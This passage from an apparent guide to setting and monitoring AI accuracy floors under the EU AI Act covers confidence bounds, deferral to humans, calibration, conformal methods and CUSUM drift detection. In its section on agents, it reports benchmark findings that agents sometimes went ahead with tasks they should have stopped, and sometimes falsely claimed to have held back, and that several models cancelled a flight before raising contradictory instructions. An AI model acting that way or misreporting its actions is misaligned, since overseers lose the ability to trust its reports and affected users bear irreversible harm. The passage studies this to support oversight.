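A provider could turn that aim into a trigger by limiting the accuracy gap between groups, but it could then meet the limit by making the system less accurate for the majority without improving it for anyone else. Setting a minimum accuracy for each group avoids this, and a provider can also limit the gap if unequal treatment is itself the concern.

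A group floor is hard to verify when the test includes few people from that group. A test of 500 employees from the company above would include about 50 from the smaller group. Even if the system got all 50 right, the provider could conclude with 95% confidence only that its accuracy for that group was at least 94.2%. The provider can test extra people from small groups and then weight the results so that the overall figure still reflects the whole workforce.

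Checking more groups also raises the chance of error. If a provider calculates a 95% bound for each of ten groups, the chance that at least one is too optimistic can reach about 40%. Statisticians usually respond by requiring stronger evidence for each group, which takes still more cases. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also warn that a test that balances only one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination against combinations of groups, such as older women from one region. No provider can have a well-tested minimum for every combination, so it has to choose those where it has most reason to expect harm.

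### The incentive to declare a low floor

A provider that sets its own floor has a reason to set it low, because a low floor produces fewer alerts, customer complaints and occasions to repair the system. In Guide 13's example, the promotion system scores 99.8% in its first test but has a floor of 98%, so it could make ten times as many errors without falling below it.

Competition does only a little to push providers toward a high minimum. Customers prefer accurate systems, which gives providers a reason to state high figures, but a provider can advertise the 99.8% from its test and guarantee a much lower number in the instructions. A customer who buys the system for its advertised accuracy then gets alerts based on the lower number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the Act's open wording leaves room for misguided thresholds that may lead to harm.

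The documentation should state the test result and the floor side by side, and explain the gap by describing how the additional errors would affect people. A deployer can also set a stricter floor, so a hospital that can tolerate only half as many errors as the provider allows does not have to wait for the provider's alert.

Setting the minimum too high also causes problems. If a provider promised 99.8% accuracy because its system once scored 99.8%, about half of its later tests would fall short by chance alone, and the overseers would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

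### What a test result can guarantee

The results in Guide 13's example decline from 99.8% to 99.6% to 99.2%, but all are above the 98% minimum. AESIA does not say how many employees each test covered, and the meaning of the results depends heavily on that number.

If each test covered 500 employees, the system made one error, then two, then four, and that increase could be due to chance. If the system's accuracy had not changed and five errors were split at random between the first and third tests, at least four would fall in the third about 19% of the time. With 5,000 employees per test, the same percentages would mean 10 errors in the first test and 40 in the third, which would be very hard to explain by chance.

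The comparison with the floor has the same weakness, because a measured accuracy of 99.2% is an estimate of how the system performs in general, and a smaller test gives a less certain estimate. A *lower confidence bound* accounts for this uncertainty by giving the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the result. A one-sided 95% bound is 100% minus the error rate at which the system would have only a 5% chance of making as few errors as it did in the test.

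With 2 errors in 250 cases, the error rate *u* has to satisfy this equation, whose three terms are the chances of no error, one error and two errors:

(1 − *u*)²⁵⁰ + 250*u*(1 − *u*)²⁴⁹ + 31,125*u*²(1 − *u*)²⁴⁸ = 0.05

The solution is about 2.50%, so the lower bound on accuracy is 97.50%. The same calculation for 4 errors in 500 cases has five terms and gives a bound of 98.18%. Measured accuracy is 99.2% in both tests, but only the larger test supports a guarantee of 98%.

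The difference arises because a low error rate is more likely to occur by luck in a smaller sample. A system whose true accuracy is 98% would make 4 or fewer errors in 500 cases only about 3% of the time. It would make 2 or fewer errors in 250 cases about 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

The practical rule is to compare the floor with the lower bound, and not with the measured accuracy. For a floor of 98%, the rule allows the following results:

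| Cases tested | Most errors allowed | Measured accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 100% |
| 250 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 500 | 4 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 98.8% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 98.3% |

With fewer than 149 cases, even a perfect score cannot support a 98% guarantee at this level of confidence. If a company evaluates 40 employees by hand each year and the system agrees with the team about all of them, the result supports a floor of at most 92.8%. The provider could pool results from several similar customers or declare a floor that it can test.

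The lower-bound rule also gives the provider a reason to collect more labels. Suppose a system's true accuracy has fallen to 97%. It has a 56% chance of scoring at least 98% in a test of 50 cases, but an 11% chance in a test of 500. If only measured accuracy counted, a provider that wanted to avoid alerts would choose the small test. Under the lower-bound rule, the small test can never support the guarantee.

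The rule can raise alerts about good systems when the test is small. A system with a true accuracy of 99% is comfortably above the floor, but it would fail a test of 500 cases more than half the time and almost never fail a test of 5,000. Where labels are scarce, a deployer might reasonably prefer a lower floor to constant alerts. Such alerts still fit AESIA's recommendation, which concerns accuracy that the provider cannot guarantee, because the provider cannot tell from so few cases whether the system's accuracy is 99% or 97%.

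A system can fail the test even though its true accuracy is still above the floor. Even a measured accuracy of 97.5%, with 25 errors in 1,000 cases, is compatible with a true accuracy of about 98.3%. An accuracy shortfall can therefore be either a proven fall below the floor or a lack of proof that the system meets it, and the alert should tell the overseer which has occurred. After a proven fall, people should check or replace the system's decisions. Otherwise, the best response may be to label more cases quickly and, if errors could do serious harm, have people check decisions in the meantime.

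Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask how much of the range of plausible results should lie above the acceptance threshold, but do not settle on an answer. In Guide 9, AESIA asks providers to document error margins and suggests reporting confidence intervals, without saying how to compare them with the minimum. The lower-bound rule is one answer, and its 95% confidence level is a convention. At 99% confidence, the bound for 4 errors in 500 cases drops to 97.7%, so the guarantee fails.

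The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, that they are a random sample of the system's real work, and that the labels are correct. Five hundred photographs of 100 patients contain less information than one photograph each of 500 patients. After a merger like the one in Guide 13, a bound based on the old workforce is not reliable for the new employees, however many cases it rests on.

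Many machine learning teams estimate uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new test sets at random from the original one and measuring how much the score varies. This works for metrics that have no simple formula, but it can mislead when errors are very rare. If the original test contains no errors, every new set scores 100%, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. For simple counts of right and wrong answers, the exact calculation is safer.

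### A warning level above the floor

A trigger at the floor fires only when the guarantee has already failed. A provider can add a *warning level* above the floor, which calls for attention while there is still time to prevent a shortfall. Here is Guide 13's example with 500 employees in each test, a floor of 98% and a warning level of 98.5%, both compared with the lower bound:

| Errors | Measured accuracy | Lower bound | Result |
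|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 99.05% | No alert |
| 2 | 99.6% | 98.75% | No alert |
| 4 | 99.2% | 98.18% | Warning |

The third test now produces a warning, though the guarantee still holds. A fifth error in that test would have broken the guarantee, since 5 errors in 500 cases give a bound of 97.9%.

A provider can respond more mildly to a warning than to a shortfall. It might check whether the four errors share a cause, or run the next test sooner and make it larger. If a new test of 1,000 employees found 8 errors, measured accuracy would still be 99.2%, but the lower bound would rise to about 98.6% and the warning would end. The provider should fix the size of the new test in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

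The gap between the two levels should depend on how fast accuracy might fall and how long a response takes. If measured accuracy could drop by 0.4 percentage points a month, and the company needs two months to train enough people to take over from the system, the gap should be at least 0.8 points. That puts the warning level at 98.8%. The warning would then come at the second test, but there would also be more false alarms.

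### How costs should move both levels

The right floor depends on what happens when people take over. They cost money, and they make mistakes too. If the system decides alone, the average cost of a case is its error rate times the cost of an error. If a person decides instead, the average cost is the price of the review plus the person's own error rate times the cost of an error. The two are equal when

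system's error rate = human error rate + (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

The minimum accuracy should be set at the point where using the system costs as much as human review, including the cost of errors in both cases. Suppose a wrong promotion decision costs €20,000, a manual review costs €200, and reviewers are wrong in 1% of cases. Human review then costs an average of €400 per decision. The system's errors cost the same at an error rate of 2%, so the minimum accuracy is 98%. If an error costs €100,000, the minimum rises to 98.8%. If an error still costs €20,000 but a review costs €600, the minimum falls to 96%.

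When errors cost far more than reviews, the last term is close to zero and the floor approaches human accuracy, which is Schnurr's standard. When errors cost little, the formula allows a system to be somewhat less accurate than people because it saves them time. Under Schnurr's rule, the provider would have to show that this benefit is important enough.

The formula is a rough guide. It needs reviewers' error rate when an alert suddenly sends them hundreds of cases, which may be much higher than their usual rate. It should also count harm to everyone affected. A company's accounts may show what a bad promotion costs the company, but not the harm to the employee who was unfairly passed over. Where one kind of error is much worse than another, as with melanoma, each needs its own cost. Some people will reject any figure in euros for errors that can kill. The provider can then at least say how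 many needless reviews it would accept to prevent one such error.

More harmful errors also justify a wider gap between the warning level and the floor, and perhaps a 99% bound instead of a 95% one, because a late response does more damage. Expensive human review lowers the floor, but it is a poor reason to remove the warning, since the first response can be to collect a few hundred extra labels rather than have humans take over completely. If labels are expensive, for example because each one requires a panel of doctors, the provider will have to accept a narrower gap or more false warnings.

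## How can a system recognise a single output that should go to a human?

A provider can compare the cost of an error with the cost of human review for a single output as well as for a whole system, but it needs the probability that the output is wrong. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970), a paper on pattern recognition, gives the classic version of the rule.

Suppose an error costs 1 and a referral to a human costs *d*. If the system's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, letting the system decide costs 1 − *p* on average. A referral costs *d* whatever the answer is. The referral is cheaper when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, so the rule is:

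refer the case when *p* < 1 − *d*

In the promotion example, a wrong decision costs €20,000 and a human decision costs €400 on average, including the cost of reviewers' mistakes. So *d* is 0.02 and the threshold is 98%.

| Probability that the system is right | Average cost if the system decides | Average cost if a human decides | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | €100 | €400 | System |
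| 97% | €600 | €400 | Human |
| 60% | €8,000 | €400 | Human |

A confidence threshold of 98% is stricter than an accuracy floor of 98%, because it must be met in each case rather than on average. If the system has a 97% chance of being right for each of half the employees and a 99.5% chance for each of the others, it could decide every case and be right 98.25% of the time, which is above the floor. Chow's rule would still send the 97% cases to human resources, because that costs €200 less per case.

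When one kind of error is much worse than another, each possible answer needs its own threshold. Suppose a missed melanoma is as bad as 50 needless biopsies, and consulting a dermatologist, who is always right, is a fifth as bad as one needless biopsy. The system should then clear a mole without asking only if the probability of melanoma is below 0.4%, so it should still ask when it is 99% sure the mole is harmless. It should order a biopsy without asking only if the probability of melanoma is above 80%.

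### Checking the probabilities

Chow's rule fails if the probabilities are wrong. If the promotion system gives 99% confidence to a group of answers but only 90% of them are right, the rule would still leave those decisions to the system, even though each costs €2,000 on average, five times as much as a human decision.

Exact probabilities matter most near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a referral cost of 0.2, which sets the threshold at 80%. The system then makes the decision itself whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. A provider with few labels should therefore check calibration mainly around the threshold.

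To measure calibration, a provider groups labelled cases by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. Suppose the promotion system gives 99% confidence for 600 employees and is right for 588 (98%). For another 400, it gives 90% confidence and is right for 320 (80%). The gaps are 1 and 10 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap weighted by group size, which here is 4.6 points.

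This measure has two weaknesses. Its result depends on how the provider draws the groups, and a system can score perfectly without helping anyone choose which cases to refer to a human. For example, a system that is right 98% of the time and gives 98% confidence for every employee has no calibration error, but a trigger based on its confidence would refer either every case or none.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the *Brier score* as its main measure. This score also rewards a system for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the system's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A wrong answer has a squared difference of 0.98 at 99% confidence but only 0.36 at 60%. The expected score is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability of being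 right, so exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse.

A provider can often reduce overconfidence without retraining the model. One method, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. The provider picks the number that makes the probabilities best fit labelled cases kept out of training. For a system that answers yes or no, dividing by 2 turns 99% confidence into about 91%. The answers stay the same, but more of them fall below the confidence threshold.

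### A threshold with a guarantee

A provider can also choose a threshold without trusting the probabilities. It needs a confidence score that is generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and enough labelled cases to find out how often the system errs above each threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this idea to modern image classifiers. The procedure has five steps:

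1. Hold out labelled cases that the system did not train on, and record its answer and confidence for each.
2. Pick a threshold and count the errors among the *accepted* cases, those at or above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases. This is the same calculation as the lower bound on accuracy.
4. Do this for other thresholds, and correct for the number of attempts.
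5. Of the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, keep the one with the highest coverage.

If the provider fixes the threshold in advance, the smallest test that can support a 2% error limit at 95% confidence is again 149 cases with no errors, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. Only accepted cases count, so a system that accepts 60% of its cases would need about 250 labelled cases.

Testing many thresholds, like checking many groups, requires stronger evidence for each one. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by the number of attempts. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes at least 297 accepted cases even if none contains an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv limited the number of attempts by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds, so 5,000 labelled cases required only 13 tests.

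They tried the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their network classified about 93.5% of the images correctly when it had to answer every time. They set a limit on the error rate, demanded 99.9% confidence that the network would respect it, and then checked the result on new images:

| Limit on errors | Errors on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
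| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

Reducing errors from about 6.5% to under 1% therefore meant sending roughly one image in five to a person. That is worthwhile if someone can review that many images, but impossible for an insulin pump that makes 45 predictions a minute.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, generalised the approach to many kinds of error and found a cheaper way to correct for several attempts. In *fixed sequence testing*, the provider starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones in an order it has set beforehand, and stops at the first failure. Here is an example with 1,000 labelled cases, a limit of 2% and 95% confidence:

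| Threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Upper bound on error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 250 | 1 | 1.88% | Pass |
| 97% | 500 | 4 | 1.82% | Pass |
| 95% | 700 | 7 | 1.87% | Pass |
| 90% | 850 | 13 | 2.42% | Fail |

The provider sets the threshold at 95%, so the system decides about 70% of cases. Each test can use the full 95% level because a bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

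At the 90% threshold, the observed error rate was only 1.5%, so a provider that ignored the bound would have accepted that threshold and gained 15 points of coverage.

*Learn then Test* can also enforce several limits at once, which helps with inputs unlike any the system has processed. A classifier may be very confident about such an input, so a confidence threshold alone can miss it. Angelopoulos and colleagues added a separate detector for unfamiliar images to a CIFAR-10 classifier and allowed it to reject at most 5% of ordinary ones. The detector caught more than 99% of 10,000 images from another collection. The complaint-sorting system could use a similar check to refer a complaint to a human if it was in a language the system had never processed.

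### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* is a related method with a simpler formula and a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that the method keeps the average of a chosen loss below a limit, as long as the loss never rises when the threshold gets stricter.

One such loss is the share of *all* cases in which the system decides alone and gets it wrong. The provider picks the loosest threshold that keeps (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) within the limit, where *k* is the number of such errors among *n* held-out cases. With 999 held-out cases and a limit of 2%, up to 19 errors are acceptable.

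This share is easy to confuse with the error rate among the cases the system accepts. If the system accepts half of all cases and gets 2% of all cases wrong this way, its error rate among accepted cases is 4%. A provider that promises 98% accuracy for the system's own decisions has to control the error rate among accepted cases, which can rise as the threshold gets stricter. For example, if one of ten accepted answers is wrong and a stricter threshold removes five right ones, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%.

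*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the standard theorem therefore does not directly cover this error rate, and describes newer methods that do. One, COIN, uses upper confidence bounds, much like the procedure above. Another, LEC, rewrites the limit as a condition on an average. With a limit of 2%, each accepted error counts as +0.98 and each accepted right answer as −0.02, and the average has to be zero or less, so it takes at least 49 right answers to offset one error.

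The conformal guarantee is also an average over all the sets of held-out cases the provider might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp area the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A provider deploys only one threshold, based on one set of cases. *Learn then Test* suits an accuracy floor better because it limits the chance that this particular threshold leads to more error than allowed.

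### What the guarantee does not cover

These methods assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones, so a merger or drift can invalidate the guarantee.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee does not cover individual outputs. With an error rate of 2%, about 20 of every 1,000 accepted outputs are wrong, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 980. As with an overall accuracy floor, the errors may be concentrated in one small group.

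Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that deferring the cases a system is least sure about often helps least where the system is weakest. They tested image and text classifiers on five datasets, each containing a pattern that usually predicts the right answer but fails for some groups. As the systems deferred more cases, overall accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst-off groups gained less accuracy than the others or lost some.

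On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the most confident half of cases instead of all of them raised accuracy for the worst group from 65% to 75%. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the system identifies hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system deferred more.

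Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead. It may then be confident and wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, and a trigger based on low confidence will not send their X-rays to a doctor. These patients may be untreated, so they are the ones a doctor most needs to see.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any deferral. Deferral then improved accuracy for all groups. This method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, which a hospital or employer may not know.

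Later work adjusts the thresholds instead. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) found that standard conformal risk control exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials after a mild change in the mix of groups. The paper's method enforces the limit for every group and subgroup at once.

Giving each group its own guarantee takes many more labels. With five groups, a 2% error limit and a Bonferroni correction, each group needs 228 accepted cases with no errors. If a small group has too few, the safe choice is to send all its cases to people, who may be slower and are not necessarily more accurate.

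### Confidence in language models

Confidence is harder to measure in a language model than in a classifier. A classifier assigns a probability to each option on a fixed list, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Companies also often withhold their models' internal probabilities from customers.

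The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the reply is more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. This is a good reason not to take the stated confidence at face value, but it can still carry information.

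ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some questions required spatial reasoning or long calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something the model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Random guessing with an honest 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875.

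| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| Random guessing, 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had given the same confidence every time, its score could not have been better than about 0.143, so its stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. But five of the 15 models, including Flash-Lite, one of the newest, did worse than honest guessing. A provider therefore has to check the exact model it uses, and check again when it switches models. The human comparison is weak because it rests on one volunteer, who had a minute per question and access to the internet.

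All of these models now have successors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests the factual knowledge of current models and lets them decline to answer. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. By early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 67 on a harder version.

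That is a large improvement, but it does not mean the model reliably declines when it should. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. If one wrong answer cancels one right answer, as the scale suggests, it answered about 12% wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. So when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. A low rate is useful for a trigger, but a provider has to consider it together with coverage, because a model that refused every question would score 0%.

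### Agreement between repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times. The system can treat the answer as fairly safe if nine of ten responses agree, and refer the case to a human if they split evenly. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes *semantic entropy*, which measures disagreement after grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the capital of France" count as agreement. It is 0 when all ten agree, about 0.33 for a nine-to-one split, and about 0.69 for an even split between two answers.

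Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal errors that a single answer would not, even on easy questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that Google DeepMind measured how often models get easy questions right every time, and the best model scored 92.4%. On the remaining questions, a user who asked only once could have received a right or wrong answer.

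Agreement between repeated answers doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore argues against relying on entropy alone to decide when a model should answer. Asking ten times also costs about ten times as much, which may be acceptable for a promotion but not for every message to a customer service chatbot.

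### Escalation with a guarantee

The methods for guaranteed thresholds also work with language models, because they do not depend on where the confidence score comes from. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied them to models that judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

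A model's stated confidence was a poor basis for choosing which outputs to send to a human. On one dataset, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence separated its right and wrong judgements barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.55. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the model five times, each time with example judgements from a different person, and averaged the results. This raised the area to 0.72 and reduced the calibration error from 0.215 to 0.095.

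They then set thresholds by fixed sequence testing, with 500 labelled cases and 90% confidence. The target was 85% agreement with people on real chatbot conversations, where GPT-4 agreed with them about 78% of the time if it judged every case. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Take GPT-4's confidence at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
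| Choose GPT-4's threshold by observed agreement | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Use upper bounds and escalate through three models | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The strongest practical argument for the upper bound is that choosing a threshold by observed agreement failed almost half the time, while the bound achieved the guaranteed reliability at similar coverage. The models tested are now old, but the statistical problem is the same for newer ones.

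The guarantee covers agreement with human preferences, not correctness. People agreed with each other less often on the cases the models declined to judge (82%) than on the cases the models judged (90%). Some of the declined cases may have no clearly right answer, so sending them to one person might not settle them.

### Agents that should stop and ask

An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a booking system. It may have to recognise a problem halfway through a task, and a mistake can be irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to complete, and the other had a single change, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records, that should have made the agent refuse or ask for clarification.

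On average, the agents handled 80.6% of the safe versions correctly, but only 59.1% of the versions where they should have stopped. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, a measure on which an agent that always acted or always refused would have scored zero. Newer models may do better, but agents that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping, so a provider shouldn't assume that a more capable model will ask when it should.

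When the agents should have stopped, their behaviour fell into four types:

| Behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without clearly refusing or asking | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last type is rare but the most dangerous, because an overseer who reads the agent's message will think nothing has happened. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents were also no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only required a report.

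In tasks where the problem emerged along the way, 74% of the failures came after the warning sign had already appeared in a tool's output, so better detection alone would not have solved this. A safer design puts a check outside the model, between its decision and the action. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks an action when the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit how often the actions a phone-operating agent carries out are harmful.

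The referral must also give someone enough information to act on. *EARS* (2026), which concerns agents that report to a coordinating agent, argues that an agent should explain why it stopped and what the coordinator can do next. A human overseer needs at least as much information. If an agent stops in the middle of changing a booking without explanation, the overseer has to find out whether the original flight still exists before deciding what to do next.

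## How can a fall in overall accuracy be detected during use?

When a system refers a doubtful case to a person, that person's decision also labels the case. The cases the system decides alone usually get no label, although they are the ones its minimum accuracy covers. A provider that checked only the referred cases would measure accuracy on the hardest cases and learn nothing about the mistakes the system makes confidently.

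To detect a fall in accuracy, the provider first needs correct answers for a representative sample of the system's ordinary work. If too few are available, the provider has to estimate accuracy from indirect signs, which takes less work but is less reliable.

### Labels that arrive late or never

The promotion system's labels can take a year to arrive, so even a perfect statistical test could be measuring accuracy from a year earlier. Rejected employees never get labels, because nobody finds out how they would have done in the job.

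These missing labels can hide a large fall in accuracy. Suppose the system assesses 1,000 employees and recommends 100, of whom 96 do well after promotion. If 50 of the other 900 would also have done well, the system was right about 946 employees, but if 200 would have, it was right about only 796, and the company's records would be the same in both cases.

The system's decisions can also distort later measurements. In Guide 13, AESIA warns that a promotion system retrained on the results of its own recommendations will drift further towards the kinds of recommendations it made early on, and make them with more confidence. Accuracy figures can also improve without any change to the system, because its decisions gradually lead the company to give it inputs that suit it. A provider should therefore investigate an unexplained rise in accuracy as well as a fall.

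AESIA's remedy for both problems is the control sample that the human resources team assesses by hand. The sample gives the provider labels, as well as training data that the system has not influenced. Although AESIA does not mention it, the team will also promote some people whom the system would have rejected, and the company can then watch how they perform. Their performance is better evidence of the system's accuracy than the team's agreement with the system.

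The company has to choose the sample at random, and the team should decide without seeing the system's recommendation. If managers pick the employees, they may pick the difficult cases, which would make accuracy look worse than it is.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals lose their usual discrepancy audits when a system reports X-rays without radiologists. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the images the system called normal, to find missed disease that might otherwise come to light only through a patient's later illness or complaint.

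### The cumulative sum chart

Suppose a hospital's X-ray system is normally right 95% of the time. Radiologists check 20 random images a day, and the hospital wants to know quickly if accuracy falls to 90%. A single day's result is little help, because even at 95% accuracy the radiologists will find two or more errors on about 26% of days.

A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from one day to the next:

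1. Start with a sum of 0.
2. For each error, add ln(10% ÷ 5%) = ln 2, or about 0.693. An error is twice as likely at 90% accuracy as at 95%.
3. For each right answer, add ln(90% ÷ 95%), which is about −0.054. A right answer is slightly less likely at 90% accuracy.
4. If the sum drops below 0, set it back to 0.
5. Alert someone when the sum reaches 6.9.

The first five images might go like this:

| Image | System's answer | Change | Sum |
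|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | −0.054 | 0 (after the reset) |
| 2 | Wrong | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Right | −0.054 | 0.639 |
| 4 | Right | −0.054 | 0.585 |
| 5 | Wrong | +0.693 | 1.278 |

At 95% accuracy, the sum changes by an average of −0.017 per image, so it keeps returning to 0. At 90%, the average change is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054, or about +0.021, so the sum reaches 6.9 after roughly 330 labelled images, which takes 17 days at 20 labels a day. The reset at 0 makes the true average delay a little shorter.

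With 5 labels a day, the same fall would take more than two months to detect. If each label takes 30 days to arrive, detection takes 47 days instead of 17. A complete breakdown is much quicker to detect, because ten errors in a row are enough to trigger an alert.

The chart is less sensitive to falls smaller than the one the hospital designed it to detect. The sum tends to rise only when accuracy is below about 92.8%. If accuracy slipped to 93% and stayed there, an alert would take about three months on average. A hospital that cares about such a fall can run a second chart with numbers chosen to detect it, but detecting a smaller fall will take more labels.

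Factories have used charts of this kind for decades, and researchers have begun to apply them to medical AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites work by Prathapan and colleagues that uses CUSUM charts to track AI performance over time.

### Why daily tests produce false alerts

The hospital could instead run an ordinary statistical test every morning and send an alert whenever the result is significant. If each test uses only the previous day's labels and has a 5% chance of a false alert, the chance of at least one false alert in 30 days is 79%. If each test also uses all the earlier labels, the tests share data, so this chance grows more slowly, but it still rises well above 5%.

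In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested an ordinary lower bound on simulated data whose true average they knew. The bound was designed to be wrong 10% of the time, and it kept to that rate when they calculated it once. When they recalculated it after each new observation, up to 1,000, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

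A Bonferroni correction can spread the permitted 5% over all future days. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examined, the first day gets about 3% and the thirtieth gets 0.003%. This keeps false alerts rare, but by the thirtieth day the hospital would need extremely strong evidence to send an alert.

A *sequential test* avoids most of that loss. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets on every labelled X-ray that the system got it wrong. The money doubles after each error and shrinks by about 5.3% after each right answer. If accuracy is really 95%, the bet is fair:

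0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1

A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever turning €1 into €1,000. So if the balance reaches €1,000, the hospital has strong evidence that accuracy is below 95%. The hospital can check the balance after every image without raising the chance of a false alert.

The CUSUM chart uses the same bets. Its sum is the logarithm of the gambler's money, and 6.9 is the logarithm of 1,000. The only difference is that the chart resets the gambler's balance to €1 whenever it drops below that amount. Because of these resets, a false alert will eventually come, but a result by Lorden, which Podkopaev and Ramdas cite, guarantees that it takes at least 1,000 images on average. For this chart, the average is about 80,000 images, or 11 years at 20 a day.

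The reset is worth that drawback because, without it, the gambler would lose almost everything while the system was working well. After 1,000 images at 95% accuracy, the sum would be around −17. If accuracy then fell to 90%, an alert would take over 1,100 further images, instead of 330 with the reset.

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a method that is more general than this chart, because the provider doesn't have to say in advance how far accuracy might fall. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate in the original test and a lower bound on the error rate in use, which it updates as labels arrive. It sends an alert when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The provider can instead compare the lower bound with a fixed limit, which suits an accuracy floor. The method still works if labels arrive late or in batches.

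The basic test also reacts slowly after a long period with few errors, because it follows the average error rate since the start. If the system has an error rate of 5% for the first 1,000 cases and 10% after that, the average does not pass 7% for another 667 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe fixing this by starting a new test at every case and sending an alert when any of the tests fires. This has much the same effect as the reset in the CUSUM chart.

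### Making a few labels go further

If a hospital can get only a few true labels, it can combine them with a second model's guesses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the true labels to correct the second model's mistakes.

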